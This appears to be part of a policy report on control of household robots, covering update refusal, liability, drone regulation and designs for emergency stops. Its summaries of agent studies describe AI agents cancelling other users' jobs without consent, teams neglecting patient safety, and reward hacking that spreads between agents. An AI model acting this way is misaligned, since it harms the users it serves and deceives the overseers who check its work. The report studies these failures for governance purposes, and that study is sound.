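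Patches arrive quickly because updates are automatic, which doesn't require a single controller. Ten makers could each update their own robots automatically, and a household that picks its own software could accept automatic updates from a developer it trusts. But each extra maker or developer has to notice the flaw and write a fix, and the router makers show that many don't.

Owners can also have good reasons to refuse an update. It might remove a function that a disabled person relies on, send camera footage to a new advertising partner, or crash a robot that was working well. During a political crisis, the update itself might be an attack. Owners usually cannot tell what kind of update they are getting, because a security fix and a new restriction can arrive in the same file with the same short description.

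An owner who refuses leaves only one robot exposed, but if 5% of a million owners refuse, 50,000 robots stay exposed, as many as in the automatic example. That is true even if every owner had a sensible reason for refusing.

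## Coordination failures among owners and among their robots

When an owner refuses a security update, other people carry much of the risk. If attackers hijack the robot and use it to injure someone next door, the owner may lose only the time it takes to reset the machine. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and it leads even sensible, well-informed people to spend too little on prevention. The AI agents that run the robots can create a similar problem by serving their own households well while leaving the neighbours worse off.

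### Why owners spend too little on security

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, each own a robot and can pay $100 a year for security that always prevents hijacking. Attackers have a 2% chance each year of hijacking an unsecured robot. A hijacking costs the robot's owner $2,000 in repairs and the neighbour $20,000 in injuries and damage. On average, an unsecured robot therefore costs its owner $40 a year and the neighbour $400. The table shows what each loses per year.

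| | Ben secures his robot | Ben doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Ana secures hers | Ana $100, Ben $100 | Ana $500, Ben $40 |
| Ana doesn't | Ana $40, Ben $500 | Ana $440, Ben $440 |

Ana and Ben each save $60 by not paying for security, whatever the other does. But if neither pays, each loses $440 a year, compared with $100 if both pay. Two neighbours could agree to pay, but a million owners whose robots might injure strangers cannot easily make such a deal. The European Union cited costs "for users and society" as a reason for its Cyber Resilience Act, and added that buyers often lack the information to choose secure products.

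Laws and insurance can change Ana's choice by changing what an unsecured robot costs her. The next table leaves out harm from Ben's robot, which Ana can't prevent.

| Rule | Ana's yearly cost if she secures her robot | If she doesn't | Her cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $100 | $40 | Don't secure |
| She always pays for harm to Ben | $100 | $440 | Secure |
| She pays in one case out of ten | $100 | $80 | Don't secure |
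| Insurance at a flat $200 | $300 | $240 | Don't secure |
| Insurance at $10 if secured, $410 if not | $110 | $450 | Secure |
| Minimum standard adds $100 a year to the price | $100 | Not for sale | Secure |

Liability works here only if Ana is more than 15% likely to have to pay for the harm. Ben would probably know whose robot hurt him, but he might not be able to show why. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026), Yoav Levy, whose company Upstream sells monitoring for connected machines, says that a hacked robot, a faulty one and a misconfigured one can all cause the same damage. Depending on the cause, a different party may be liable and a different insurance policy may apply.

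Insurance makes sure Ben gets his money, but a flat premium removes Ana's reason to be careful. An insurer can restore that reason by charging more for unsecured robots, if it can check them. A minimum security standard requires no lawsuit or inspection of Ana's home, and a maker can often meet it for less than each owner would spend securing a robot.

The standard is also the only one of these rules likely to do much against catastrophes. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of being hijacked and causing $5 million of harm. That is $100 of harm a year on average, but an owner with $500,000 in savings and insurance can lose only a tenth of the $5 million, so the owner's average loss from lawsuits would be $10 a year. Causation is also hard to prove in a mass attack. If the attacker needed 50,000 robots and had 60,000, each owner could truthfully argue that the attack would have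 succeeded without their robot.

### Who pays when a household robot injures someone

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a robot's manufacturer usually has to pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if it was not careless. The directive counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. According to its recitals, a cybersecurity weakness can itself be a defect.

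The maker remains liable for as long as it can update the robot, including for harm from bad updates and missing safety updates. If a hacker exploits a defect, the maker still owes the victim full compensation, and it cannot use a contract to avoid liability. Victims have to prove the defect, but courts must presume one if the maker withholds evidence it has to disclose, or if the robot obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. An older robot could come under the new rules if an update changes it substantially.

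These rules work well under central control, because the company that can reprogram the robots pays when their software is unsafe, but they work badly when households have full control. The directive exempts free, open-source software that people develop outside a business. Someone who substantially modifies a robot becomes liable as its manufacturer only if they supply it or put it into service commercially, so a family that alters its own robot doesn't take on that liability. The original maker may be able to avoid liability by showing that the defect arose later, outside its control. A stranger hurt by that robot might then have to sue the family under ordinary national law and prove carelessness.

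National governments had until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive. With less than four months left, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and twelve other countries had drafts, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

American victims depend more on general liability law and private insurance. Home insurance often includes personal liability cover, for which Fortune suggests a limit of $300,000 to $500,000. But the people closest to the robot are members of the household, and this cover generally excludes injuries to them, according to another Fortune guide. It also excludes harm the policyholder causes on purpose. Business cover may shrink. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Face a New Risk From Autonomous Robots*.

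In China, rental companies have often paid to avoid a dispute. In March 2026 a humanoid robot performing martial arts in a Linyi shopping centre struck a boy with its leg after he climbed over a safety line. The robot couldn't stop in time. The rental company paid all his medical costs, according to Legal Daily's *机器人租赁纠纷频发，责任如何认定* (2026). Lawyers told the newspaper that an operator's employer is usually liable for the operator's mistakes, the organiser for an unsafe venue and the manufacturer for a design defect. If several are at fault, they share the cost. The country's first insurance payout for such a robot came that April, when an insurer paid 5,976.87 yuan (less than $1,000) after a rented machine fell over.

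### One agent per household

Even with perfect security, robots that serve different households would sometimes need the same lift, charging point or ambulance entrance. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested how AI agents handle such conflicts in software. They ran five leading models through 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. In some runs, a single coordinator agent served every user. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other in only some of these runs.

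In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table shows how much value each arrangement achieved, as a percentage of the best possible plan.

| Model | One coordinator | Separate agents with messages | Separate agents without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger groups did nothing. Among Sonnet 5 agents, 66% acted at some point in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. Others were too assertive. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

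A second setting was a fully booked clinic, where agents had to fit in urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 57% of the time with separate agents and 93% with a coordinator. In a third setting, agents placed group orders for food or lodging. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the key request from another user, but had it in view only about half to two-thirds of the time.

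Simple rules fixed much of this. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 group orders, 73% succeeded if checkout was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without that rule. In the clinic, better instructions raised Opus 5's separate agents from 71% to 95%, above the 84% the coordinator reached without them. Separate agents can therefore work well together if someone writes good shared procedures and every agent follows them. Households with different software would have to agree on the procedures first.

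### When safety is nobody's job

Agents can also neglect safety when they share a goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

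With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two weakest. But in a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

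Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Programmers in the team kept to their own parts. They were less likely to test the whole system, notice that it would miss sick patients, or fix the problem once they noticed. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained much less in the news task.

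Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that could change anyone's work to make the whole system safe. An apartment building could appoint a similar lead for its robots, but attackers would have reason to hijack an agent with that much authority over other families' machines.

### Cheating that spreads

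Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how bad behaviour spreads between agents. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed the test, and agents could pass it only by using a trick that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

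Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate cheat and the system accept the work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw those cheats still went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Most of these figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

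For robots, the equivalent might be a shortcut that spreads through a shared log of completed chores. A robot could skip checking that a stairwell is clear, finish sooner and get a good rating, and other robots might copy it. If the robots in an apartment block ran several different AI models and some of those models reliably refused the shortcut, it would have fewer ways to spread, just as a computer worm does when some robots are immune.

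### How far these results apply to robots

None of the three studies used a robot. The agents wrote code, edited calendars and sent messages, and the researchers designed the tasks to create conflicts or temptations. Most household chores involve no other household, and today's robots have little need to coordinate with robots in other homes. The results are most relevant to future robots that share spaces, records or emergency procedures. Mistakes would matter more there because rerunning a program can't undo physical harm, such as a fall down the stairs.

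The studies are also weaker evidence for central control than they appear. The agents in Vaid's and in Srinivasan and colleagues' studies worked in teams with common instructions, as robots in a company-run fleet would. A fleet of a million robots could therefore suffer from diffusion of responsibility and copied cheating even with a single owner. The coordinator in Paliskara and colleagues' study could read all sixteen users' requests at once. No current system could follow events in a million homes that closely, and many families wouldn't want it to.

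### A flaw discovered at night

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a security researcher sees attackers using a flaw in a Wi-Fi chip. Five makers have put the chip in 200,000 household robots. The researcher alerts every company she can find, but the companies differ in how they can respond. The figures in the table are invented.

| Maker | Robots | Who can stop them | Still running at 3 a.m. | Still running at 9 a.m. |
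|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90,000 | Night staff, remotely | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60,000 | An executive, remotely, but she is asleep until 7 | 60,000 | 0 |
| C | 30,000 | Owners, after an alert in the app | 27,000 | 12,000 |
| D (bankrupt) | 15,000 | Owners, if they see the news | 15,000 | 12,000 |
| E | 5,000 | Owners, who chose their own software and read about it on a forum | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | | 107,000 | 27,000 |

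At 3 a.m., attackers can still reach 107,000 robots, about twice the 50,000 assumed to be enough for a catastrophe in some earlier examples. More than half belong to maker B, which has central control but gave nobody on the night shift permission to use it. With that permission, the total would have fallen to 47,000.

Nobody in the example can stop another company's robots. If maker A stops its own 90,000, the attackers will know that someone has noticed and may rush to use the other 110,000 before those go offline too. Maker A might prefer to wait until all five makers are ready, but it has no way to reach maker D and no list of maker E's customers.

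Robots that only their owners can stop take the longest to shut down. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research lab for robot safety, warn that shutting down a fleet may require visiting many homes, which slows any intervention.

Now suppose that 1% of the households, or 2,000 people, depend on their robots at night to turn them in bed or bring medicine. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids do much of the fetching and cleaning. If those robots stopped, human staff could take over. But someone living alone whose robot stopped might get no help until morning, and the maker might not know that this customer depended on it at night.

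If stopping all the robots overnight killed one in 200 of these people, 10 would die. The stop would still save lives on average if the chance of an attack killing 3,000 people that night was above 1 in 300. With attackers already using the flaw, the chance could easily be higher. But if false alarms stopped the robots once a month, they would kill 120 people a year. Makers could avoid many of these deaths by keeping a voluntary register of people who need care and phoning a relative or nurse before the robot stops.

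### When owners should refuse

Independent owners can delay an emergency order, but that delay is useful if the order is wrong. The order might come from a thief with the maker's password, or from a government that wants robots to lock their owners indoors. A well-coordinated system would carry out a bad order everywhere within minutes. If 200,000 owners each installed a bad update on their own schedule, spread evenly over a week, only about 29,000 robots would have it after the first day, and the other owners could refuse it if the damage was visible by then.

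A careful maker's trial on a few robots gives owners the same protection as waiting does, but a malicious maker would skip the trial. Owners' freedom to wait therefore matters most when the maker is malicious.

Vaid's experiments give some evidence that dissent reduces cheating among AI agents. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning, 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2. But when the system had already approved the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Refusal may therefore be least effective against bad official orders, because the other robots already have an authority telling them to go ahead.

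Agents can also do better by making different choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete. Groups using the model Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent received a different number, but 5.12 when all nine received the same one. Agents with the same input tended to make the same choice and get in each other's way. In Paliskara and colleagues' clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81% of the time when they couldn't message each other and 70% when they could.

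Owners may know things that no agent or maker does, such as that the robot is holding up someone on the stairs. They are worse at judging dangers to strangers, and the unilateralist's curse means some will be wrong even with good intentions. Their refusals also need to be independent, because a million owners who follow the same influencer, or whose robots use the same AI model to judge orders, may all refuse a good order or accept a bad one.

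The case for a right to refuse is much stronger for commands to act than for commands to stop. Refusing to let a robot search a neighbour's flat protects the neighbour, but an owner who won't stop a hijacked robot puts the neighbour in danger. Some exceptions to a stop command would still be tolerable. If all 2,000 households that needed care kept their robots running that night, attackers would have too few machines to kill 3,000 people at one death per robot.

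## What drone regulation shows about governing privately owned machines

Consumer drones are the best existing test of what happens when many ordinary people own mobile machines that can hurt strangers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, has registered owners, tested pilots, sorted drones by weight and required most of them to broadcast their identity. DJI, which makes most of the drones Americans fly, also used its software for years to keep them out of restricted areas, but has since stopped. No private drone owner has caused a catastrophe so far, though drones differ from household robots in ways that make this record less reassuring.

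### Registration, weight classes and tests

The FAA opened its online register for recreational owners in December 2015. Whether owners must register a drone depends on its weight and purpose. The table shows the FAA's estimates of how many drones Americans were using in 2025.

| Type of drone | What the owner must register | Number in use |
|---|---|---|
| Under 250 g | Nothing, if the owner flies only for fun | About 885,000 |
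| 250 g to 25 kg, flown for fun | The owner's name, once, and any identity-broadcasting equipment | About 1.6 million |
| 250 g to 25 kg, other uses | Every drone | 424,516 |
| Over 25 kg | Every drone, with special permission to fly | More than 8,000 |

After ten years of registration, the US government still has only a rough idea of how many drones its citizens own. The FAA bases its estimate of 1.6 million recreational drones on its list of owners and a survey, and says the true number could be anywhere from 410,000 to 1.93 million. The estimate also conflicts with the FAA's report of about 323,000 registered owners with an average of three drones each, which would make about a million drones. The FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 "total drones registered", but that total adds commercial drones to recreational owners, who may have several drones each.

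Many people fly drones light enough to escape registration. ASSURE, a university research alliance that works with the FAA, used radio sensors to study drone traffic near several US airports and cities. Its *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) found that nearly a third of the drones whose weight the researchers could identify were under 250 grams, more than in any other weight class. Drones this light can still be dangerous. In February 2024, a 249-gram DJI Mini 3 hit an Indianapolis skyscraper 658 feet (200 metres) up and fell to the ground, reaching about 66 mph (106 km/h).

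Recreational pilots must also pass a safety test and show proof if the police ask. They had earned more than 1.25 million certificates by 2025, but certificates never expire, so the total doesn't show how many current pilots have one. Commercial pilots take a separate exam, which over 90% of candidates pass. The FAA's figures don't show whether either test makes people fly more safely.

### Remote ID

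Remote ID works like an electronic number plate. A drone uses Wi-Fi or Bluetooth to broadcast its serial number or a temporary identifier, its position, altitude and speed, and the location of its pilot or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the FAA and authorised officials can match it to an owner's name. Owners can comply with the Remote ID rule by buying a drone with the system built in, attaching a separate module, or flying without it at one of about 2,650 approved sites. The FAA has fully enforced the rule since March 2024.

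In April 2025, 50% of commercial registrations and 31% of recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, according to ASSURE. These figures only count entries in a register, although McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*, described them as the shares of drones that were broadcasting. ASSURE suspected that many owners had the equipment and hadn't listed it. Other owners may fly only at approved sites, or not at all. Nobody knows the rate of compliance, because a Remote ID sensor cannot detect a drone that isn't broadcasting.

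The signal also has a short range. McNabb noted that sensors picked it up reliably within a mile and almost never beyond ten. *Remote ID Spoofing-Aware Trajectory Planning for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) warns that a drone's owner or someone else can forge it. Remote ID is therefore better at identifying careless people who follow the equipment rules than at identifying criminals.

Even when the signal worked, the police could do little with it at first. GAO's *Drones* (2024) found that the local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID and had received no guidance on using it. To find out who owned a drone, they had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who covered the whole country and also helped with drug-smuggling cases. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, while most drone flights last less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about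 this process said it would significantly delay their response.

The FAA has since built a faster lookup system and demonstrated it to local police in March 2026, according to GAO's later updates. The Department of Homeland Security can use the system, but the Department of Justice chose not to take part. Homeland Security planned to finish its own police app by August 2025, but GAO still lists its recommendation on the app as open. Drones were broadcasting their identities for about two years before the police had a quick way to look up the owners.

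### How often pilots break the rules

US drone pilots generally have to stay below 400 feet (122 metres). ASSURE measured the maximum height of 6,037 flights and found that about 22% went higher. Some of those flights were probably legal, because commercial pilots may fly higher near a tall building.

Near airports, the FAA publishes maps with lower altitude limits, which can be zero beside a runway. In a follow-up study of flights in 2025, 58% of operations in mapped areas were above the limit, according to DroneXL (2026). This figure also overstates the number of violations, because some pilots have special permission that the sensors can't detect.

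Most of these flights were not especially dangerous. Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations* reports that nearly 93% of operations in the follow-up study took place within half a nautical mile (about 900 metres) of the pilot, and only 5.3% were above 500 feet, where crewed aircraft routinely fly. The FAA has fined some pilots and has many cases open, but with millions of drones and few investigators, most people who fly too high are unlikely to be penalized. Drones have been fairly safe mainly because they are light and most owners fly them low and close by. Strict obedience to the rules has contributed much less.

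### DJI gives up its geofence

Geofencing is software that compares a drone's GPS position with a map and stops the drone from entering certain zones. DJI introduced it in 2013 to keep drones away from places such as airports, prisons and government buildings. In 2015, a US senator proposed making it compulsory in every drone, but the bill stalled, according to Leswing (2015). DJI's geofencing therefore remained voluntary.

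That decision affected most US drone owners. DJI made more than 96% of the drones that sensors detected at 64 US locations in 2025, though DroneXL cautions that many homebuilt drones don't broadcast and so weren't counted. Estimates based on sales put DJI's share at 76% to 90%.

On 13 January 2025, DJI replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with "Enhanced Warning Zones" based on FAA maps. Owners received the change by clicking "Update" in their flight app. A pilot near an airport now gets a warning and can dismiss it by ticking a box to accept responsibility (DroneXL, 2025). DJI had made the same change in the UK and several EU countries in 2024 (DJI, 2025).

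DJI said it had created the fence when drones were new and there were few rules. It said governments now published their own maps, Remote ID made enforcement easier, and pilots were legally responsible for where they flew. But the system DJI was handing responsibility to wasn't ready. Three months later, only about half of commercial registrations listed Remote ID equipment, and the police still had no quick way to look up owners.

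Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of global policy, called the change "a remarkable shift in drone safety strategy" and worried most about pilots who don't know the restrictions. DJI denied that the change was a political reaction to possible US tariffs, according to IDGA. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* noted that the company also faced a possible ban on sales of its new models. This doesn't prove that DJI's stated reasons were false.

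### The collision over Los Angeles

Shortly before the US change, a small DJI drone collided with a "Super Scooper", a plane that was dropping water on the Los Angeles wildfires. The plane landed safely, but wing damage grounded it for days while the fires were still burning. The Droning Company's *DJI Removes No-Fly Zones* (2025) said the flight was unauthorised and questioned whether some pilots could be trusted to follow the rules without a geofence.

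The collision is weaker evidence for geofencing than it seems, because the geofence was still in force at the time. According to Videomaker's *DJI removes geofencing No Fly Zones*, the old system recognised temporary restrictions around wildfires. It did not prevent this flight, perhaps because the drone's map was out of date or didn't cover the area.

The geofence had failed before. Researchers found 24 cases between August 2018 and July 2021 in which drones came within 500 feet of piloted aircraft around Dallas-Fort Worth airport, according to General Aviation News (2023). An earlier study, described in Embry-Riddle's *Most Drones in Controlled Airspace Lack FAA Approval*, tracked only DJI drones and found that most of those in controlled airspace had no permission to be there.

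ASSURE predicted that more drones would enter protected areas once the fence was removed, but its data came from before the change. Reported drone sightings near US airports show no obvious jump since then. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 304 sightings for the last quarter of 2025, compared with 382 in the same quarter of 2019, when the fence was in force. The doubling in the headline is seasonal, since the 601 sightings in spring 2026 were slightly fewer than the 617 a year earlier.

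Sightings are a poor measure, though. In June 2026 a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone on the way into New York, but inspectors found no damage to the plane. The FAA estimates that the recreational fleet shrank by 11% in 2025, which could have hidden an increase in sightings per drone. Nobody has measured the effect of DJI's decision, partly because nobody set up a comparison beforehand.

The case is still a clear example of widespread ownership with central control over software. Hundreds of thousands of Americans owned the drones, but one company decided what the software would block. The company could weaken that limit with an update without anyone's approval, and it could presumably have used a similar update to stop the drones from flying over a whole city.

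### The December 2025 listing

On 22 December 2025, seven months before it listed foreign-made robots, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical parts to its Covered List. Congress had asked for a review of named companies, but the listing covered drones from every foreign country, according to Holland & Knight's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Made Drones And Critical Components To The Covered List* (2025).

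Like the later ban on robots, the listing kept new models off the market but let owners keep flying their drones and shops keep selling approved models. The main threat to existing drones was a block on software updates, which the FCC later waived. The FCC also has a procedure for banning further imports of older models, but had not used it on drones when Holland & Knight wrote.

Some public agencies lost much more. DroneXL reported a survey of 25 state transport departments that found 467 drones grounded or restricted, including all of Wisconsin's fleet and 90% of Colorado's. The FCC's listing does not ban flying, so separate restrictions on government drones probably explain most of these cases. Governments can evidently ground their own drones much faster than privately owned ones.

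Imports had also collapsed before the listing, so the listing can't explain the drop. The FAA counted 310,000 imported drones under 250 grams in 2024 and 9,500 in 2025, and the listing came nine days before the end of that year.

A government can go further and forbid private ownership. DroneLife, the news site that McNabb edits, reported that drone owners in Beijing were selling their aircraft before a citywide ban on keeping them took effect on 15 November. Such a ban covers machines already in people's homes, but the owners lose every benefit of having them.

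### Has private ownership led to catastrophe?

The worst incidents have come nowhere near causing thousands of deaths. In December 2023 a drone hit a sightseeing helicopter carrying three passengers over Daytona Beach, Florida. The helicopter landed safely with about $60,000 of damage, according to ASSURE. Drones accounted for 122 of the 240 near misses reported over a decade at the 30 busiest US airports, according to Fox News. A collision that brought down an airliner could kill hundreds of people, but that would still not be a catastrophe in the sense used here.

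US pilots and others reported 1,757 drone sightings near airports in the year to June 2026, or about one for every 1,700 drones. Many of those reports may be mistaken.

Reports of drones can shut an airport even when nobody has confirmed that a drone was there. In December 2018, drone sightings at London's Gatwick disrupted about 1,000 flights, and the police never established who was responsible. DroneLife reported that unidentified drones forced 19 flights to divert from Luxembourg. It also reported that a Danish investigation found no proof that drones had caused a shutdown at Copenhagen. One person with a drone, or perhaps just a false report, can therefore cause a lot of disruption without hurting anyone.

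Criminals use drones too, though it is hard to count how often. ASSURE recorded one suspicious flight that started at a fast-food restaurant in Terre Haute, Indiana, and passed over a federal prison and then a county jail. Dedrone, which sells drone detection and so benefits from high numbers, counted more than 12,600 drones in no-fly zones around US events in 2024, up 8% from 2023, according to Commercial UAV News. Most of these pilots may only have wanted to watch the event.

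Small drones have contributed to killing on a much larger scale in war. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from consumer drones in Iraq in 2016 and 2017. In Ukraine, both armies have used consumer drones to find targets and drop explosives, alongside much larger numbers of attack drones built from similar parts. These campaigns required organisations that could buy drones in bulk, arm them and train pilots, so they mainly show what a central commander can do with many cheap machines.

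Privately owned machines can quickly come under one command when their owners agree. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's defence ministry asked hobbyists to lend their drones to the army. Many people would applaud that use, but a government or movement with worse aims could make the same request of robot owners.

### How much the clean record proves

Ten years without a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If private drones had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be a 35% chance of ten years without one (0.9^10). The record makes a very high risk unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish a 5% annual risk from one near zero.

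Drones are also switched off most of the time. In the FAA's survey, recreational pilots who flew drones but not model aircraft made 26 flights in 2025, averaging 18 minutes each, or about eight hours for the year. A household robot could run for that long in a day. It would also be closer to the people it could harm, who share a home with it and may be asleep.

The drone record provides even less evidence about full household control, because most drone owners use DJI's software, which until 2025 stopped many of them from flying near airports. Almost every drone belonged to one platform, yet no attacker is known to have hijacked it to hurt people. This is mildly reassuring about central control, but a drone that sits in a cupboard and has a half-hour battery is a much less useful target than a robot that has hands and is always charged.

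### What carries over to robots inside homes

Registration is the easiest of these tools to apply to robots. It would help a maker or government find the owners when a robot needs repair, though it wouldn't stop anyone from misusing one. Being able to find owners is a large part of why car recalls work better than child seat recalls. The register would have to list each robot, as the FAA's does for commercial drones, because a list of owners alone wouldn't show who has the model with the dangerous fault.

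Drone weight classes would work badly for robots. The 30 kg NEO would fall into the heaviest class, which requires special permission from the FAA, while a lighter robot that can turn on a gas hob might face few rules. Classes based on what a robot can do would make more sense, but an update can change its abilities. Makers would also design robots to stay just under any legal limit, as drone makers have done with 249-gram models.

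Tests for owners matter less when the machine makes most of the decisions. A drone pilot steers the drone, but a family asks a robot to tidy the kitchen and the AI model works out how, so testing the model would usually be more useful than testing the family. However, an owner who installs different software has taken over some of the maker's job and could reasonably face an exam like the one for commercial drone pilots.

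People generally accept that Remote ID lets strangers locate a drone, because drones fly over other people's property. A similar signal from a household robot would pass through the walls of the home, and a burglar could use it to find out which flat contains a $20,000 machine. The broadcast would be more acceptable if the robot sent it only after leaving the building, and beacons made for robots could reveal less than a drone's does. Even then, the FAA's experience suggests building the lookup system for the police before requiring the broadcast.

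Geofencing has a similar problem. No government publishes a map of where families keep their knives or put the baby to sleep, so each household would have to draw its own zones, and an attacker could use a stolen copy of that map. A fence around the home is much simpler. If robots couldn't leave without permission, they would be harder to gather into a crowd on the street, unless the attacker had replaced the software that enforces the fence.

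Regulators would also see much less of what robots do in homes than they see of drones. Pilots, airport staff and radio sensors provide evidence about drone flights, yet the FAA still can't say how many people break its rules. After a near miss in a home, the only evidence may come from the family and the robot's own cameras. Most countries restrict when officials may enter a home, so regulators would depend on hospitals, owners who choose to complain, and manufacturers, which would have the best data but also the most reason to withhold it.

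DJI's decision shows the risk of relying on a maker's voluntary safety limits. If a robot maker stopped requiring its robots to refuse certain commands, regulators might first learn of the change from the company's announcement. In the drone case, a legal duty to keep the limit, or at least to give notice and measure the effect before removing it, would have prevented such a surprise.

The US register opened when hobbyists already had many drones, and the December 2025 listing left existing drones in use. But few homes have humanoids today, so rules adopted now would apply to almost every household robot anyone will ever own.

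## Designs that divide control between owners, makers and authorities

Owners, makers and authorities can hold different powers over the same household robot, so control doesn't have to be wholly central or wholly dispersed. A family could give the daily orders and choose the AI model, while the maker writes security fixes and outside organisations approve them. The table shows an invented example of such a division. No robot on sale is known to use all of it.

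| Power | Who holds it | What limits the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Daily commands | The household | Force and speed limits in the hardware |
| Choice of AI model | The household | The same hardware limits |
| Writing updates to the basic software | The maker | The maker can't install them alone |
| Approving those updates | Five organisations, any three of which are enough | A public log of every approved update |
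| Remote operation | Anyone the household invites | The household can end the session |
| Remote stop | Any one of five organisations | The stop soon expires unless a second organisation agrees |
| Power switch | Anyone in the room | Nothing |

### Limits built into the hardware

A hijacker can delete a speed limit that exists only in software, but can't make a motor stronger than its parts allow. Makers can also put a small chip between the main computer and the motors to cut the current when a joint moves too fast. If nobody can reprogram that chip over a network, the limit still works when someone steals a signing key or sends a malicious update, or when an owner installs an altered open-weight model.

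A robot's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which apply from 1 April 2027, recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres a second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed the 30 kg NEO would carry about 4 joules, compared with 575 at its top speed.

But motors can't detect people, so either software has to recognise a person and slow the robot down, which a hijacker could prevent, or the hardware has to keep the robot slow everywhere. A robot limited to 0.5 metres a second would take 20 seconds to cross a ten-metre flat, instead of about seven at NEO's walking speed. The Chinese standards also conflict with such a low limit, since they require humanoids to walk at 1 metre a second or more on level ground.

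Some physical protections are already on sale or in testing. NEO has a soft body, and the Figure 03, a humanoid that the American company Figure AI has tested in homes, has foam-padded limbs and touch sensors that detect forces as small as three grams, according to Ingold. If a robot were hijacked, the foam would still cushion a blow, but the sensors would help only if the software reacted to them. Limiting a robot's force also doesn't prevent harmful acts that take little force, such as turning on the gas.

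### A switch that cuts the power

A switch that physically disconnects the battery from the motors is cheap and protects against a hijacker, a malicious maker and a misaligned AI. It fails when nobody can reach it, for example because the only person at home is asleep, bedridden or a toddler.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, requires the machines it covers to have a clearly marked way to isolate them from every energy source. Unplugging is enough for a machine that runs from a socket, but a robot with a battery also needs a way to isolate it from the battery.

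A humanoid also needs power to stay upright. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, noted that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when still. If someone cut the power to a standing NEO, it could fall and release more than 200 joules, over 50 times its kinetic energy when moving at 0.5 metres a second. A maker could give the robot three seconds to kneel before a separate circuit cuts the power, whatever the main software does, but a hijacker would also have those three seconds to act.

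### Slower updates and public logs

Many software companies already use staged releases, in which a few machines get each update first. A malicious maker would skip this step unless the robots enforced a delay themselves, for example by rejecting any ordinary update until a week after its publication. Urgent fixes would need a faster route with stricter approval. Even with the delay, an attacker could write an update that behaves normally for a month before turning dangerous.

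A public log protects against secret updates. The maker adds a digital fingerprint of each update to a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly edit, and robots reject software whose fingerprint is missing. The maker then could not send a special version to one minister's robot without leaving a record in the log. Web browsers already use similar logs to catch forged website certificates.

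A public log of software updates doesn't block bad ones, and it is useless if nobody checks it. Its operator might show different lists to different robots, so several outsiders have to compare copies. INRS, France's occupational safety institute, notes that the Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to their software. That evidence would help investigators after an accident, but an owner can't use one robot's record to check whether the neighbours' robots received the same software.

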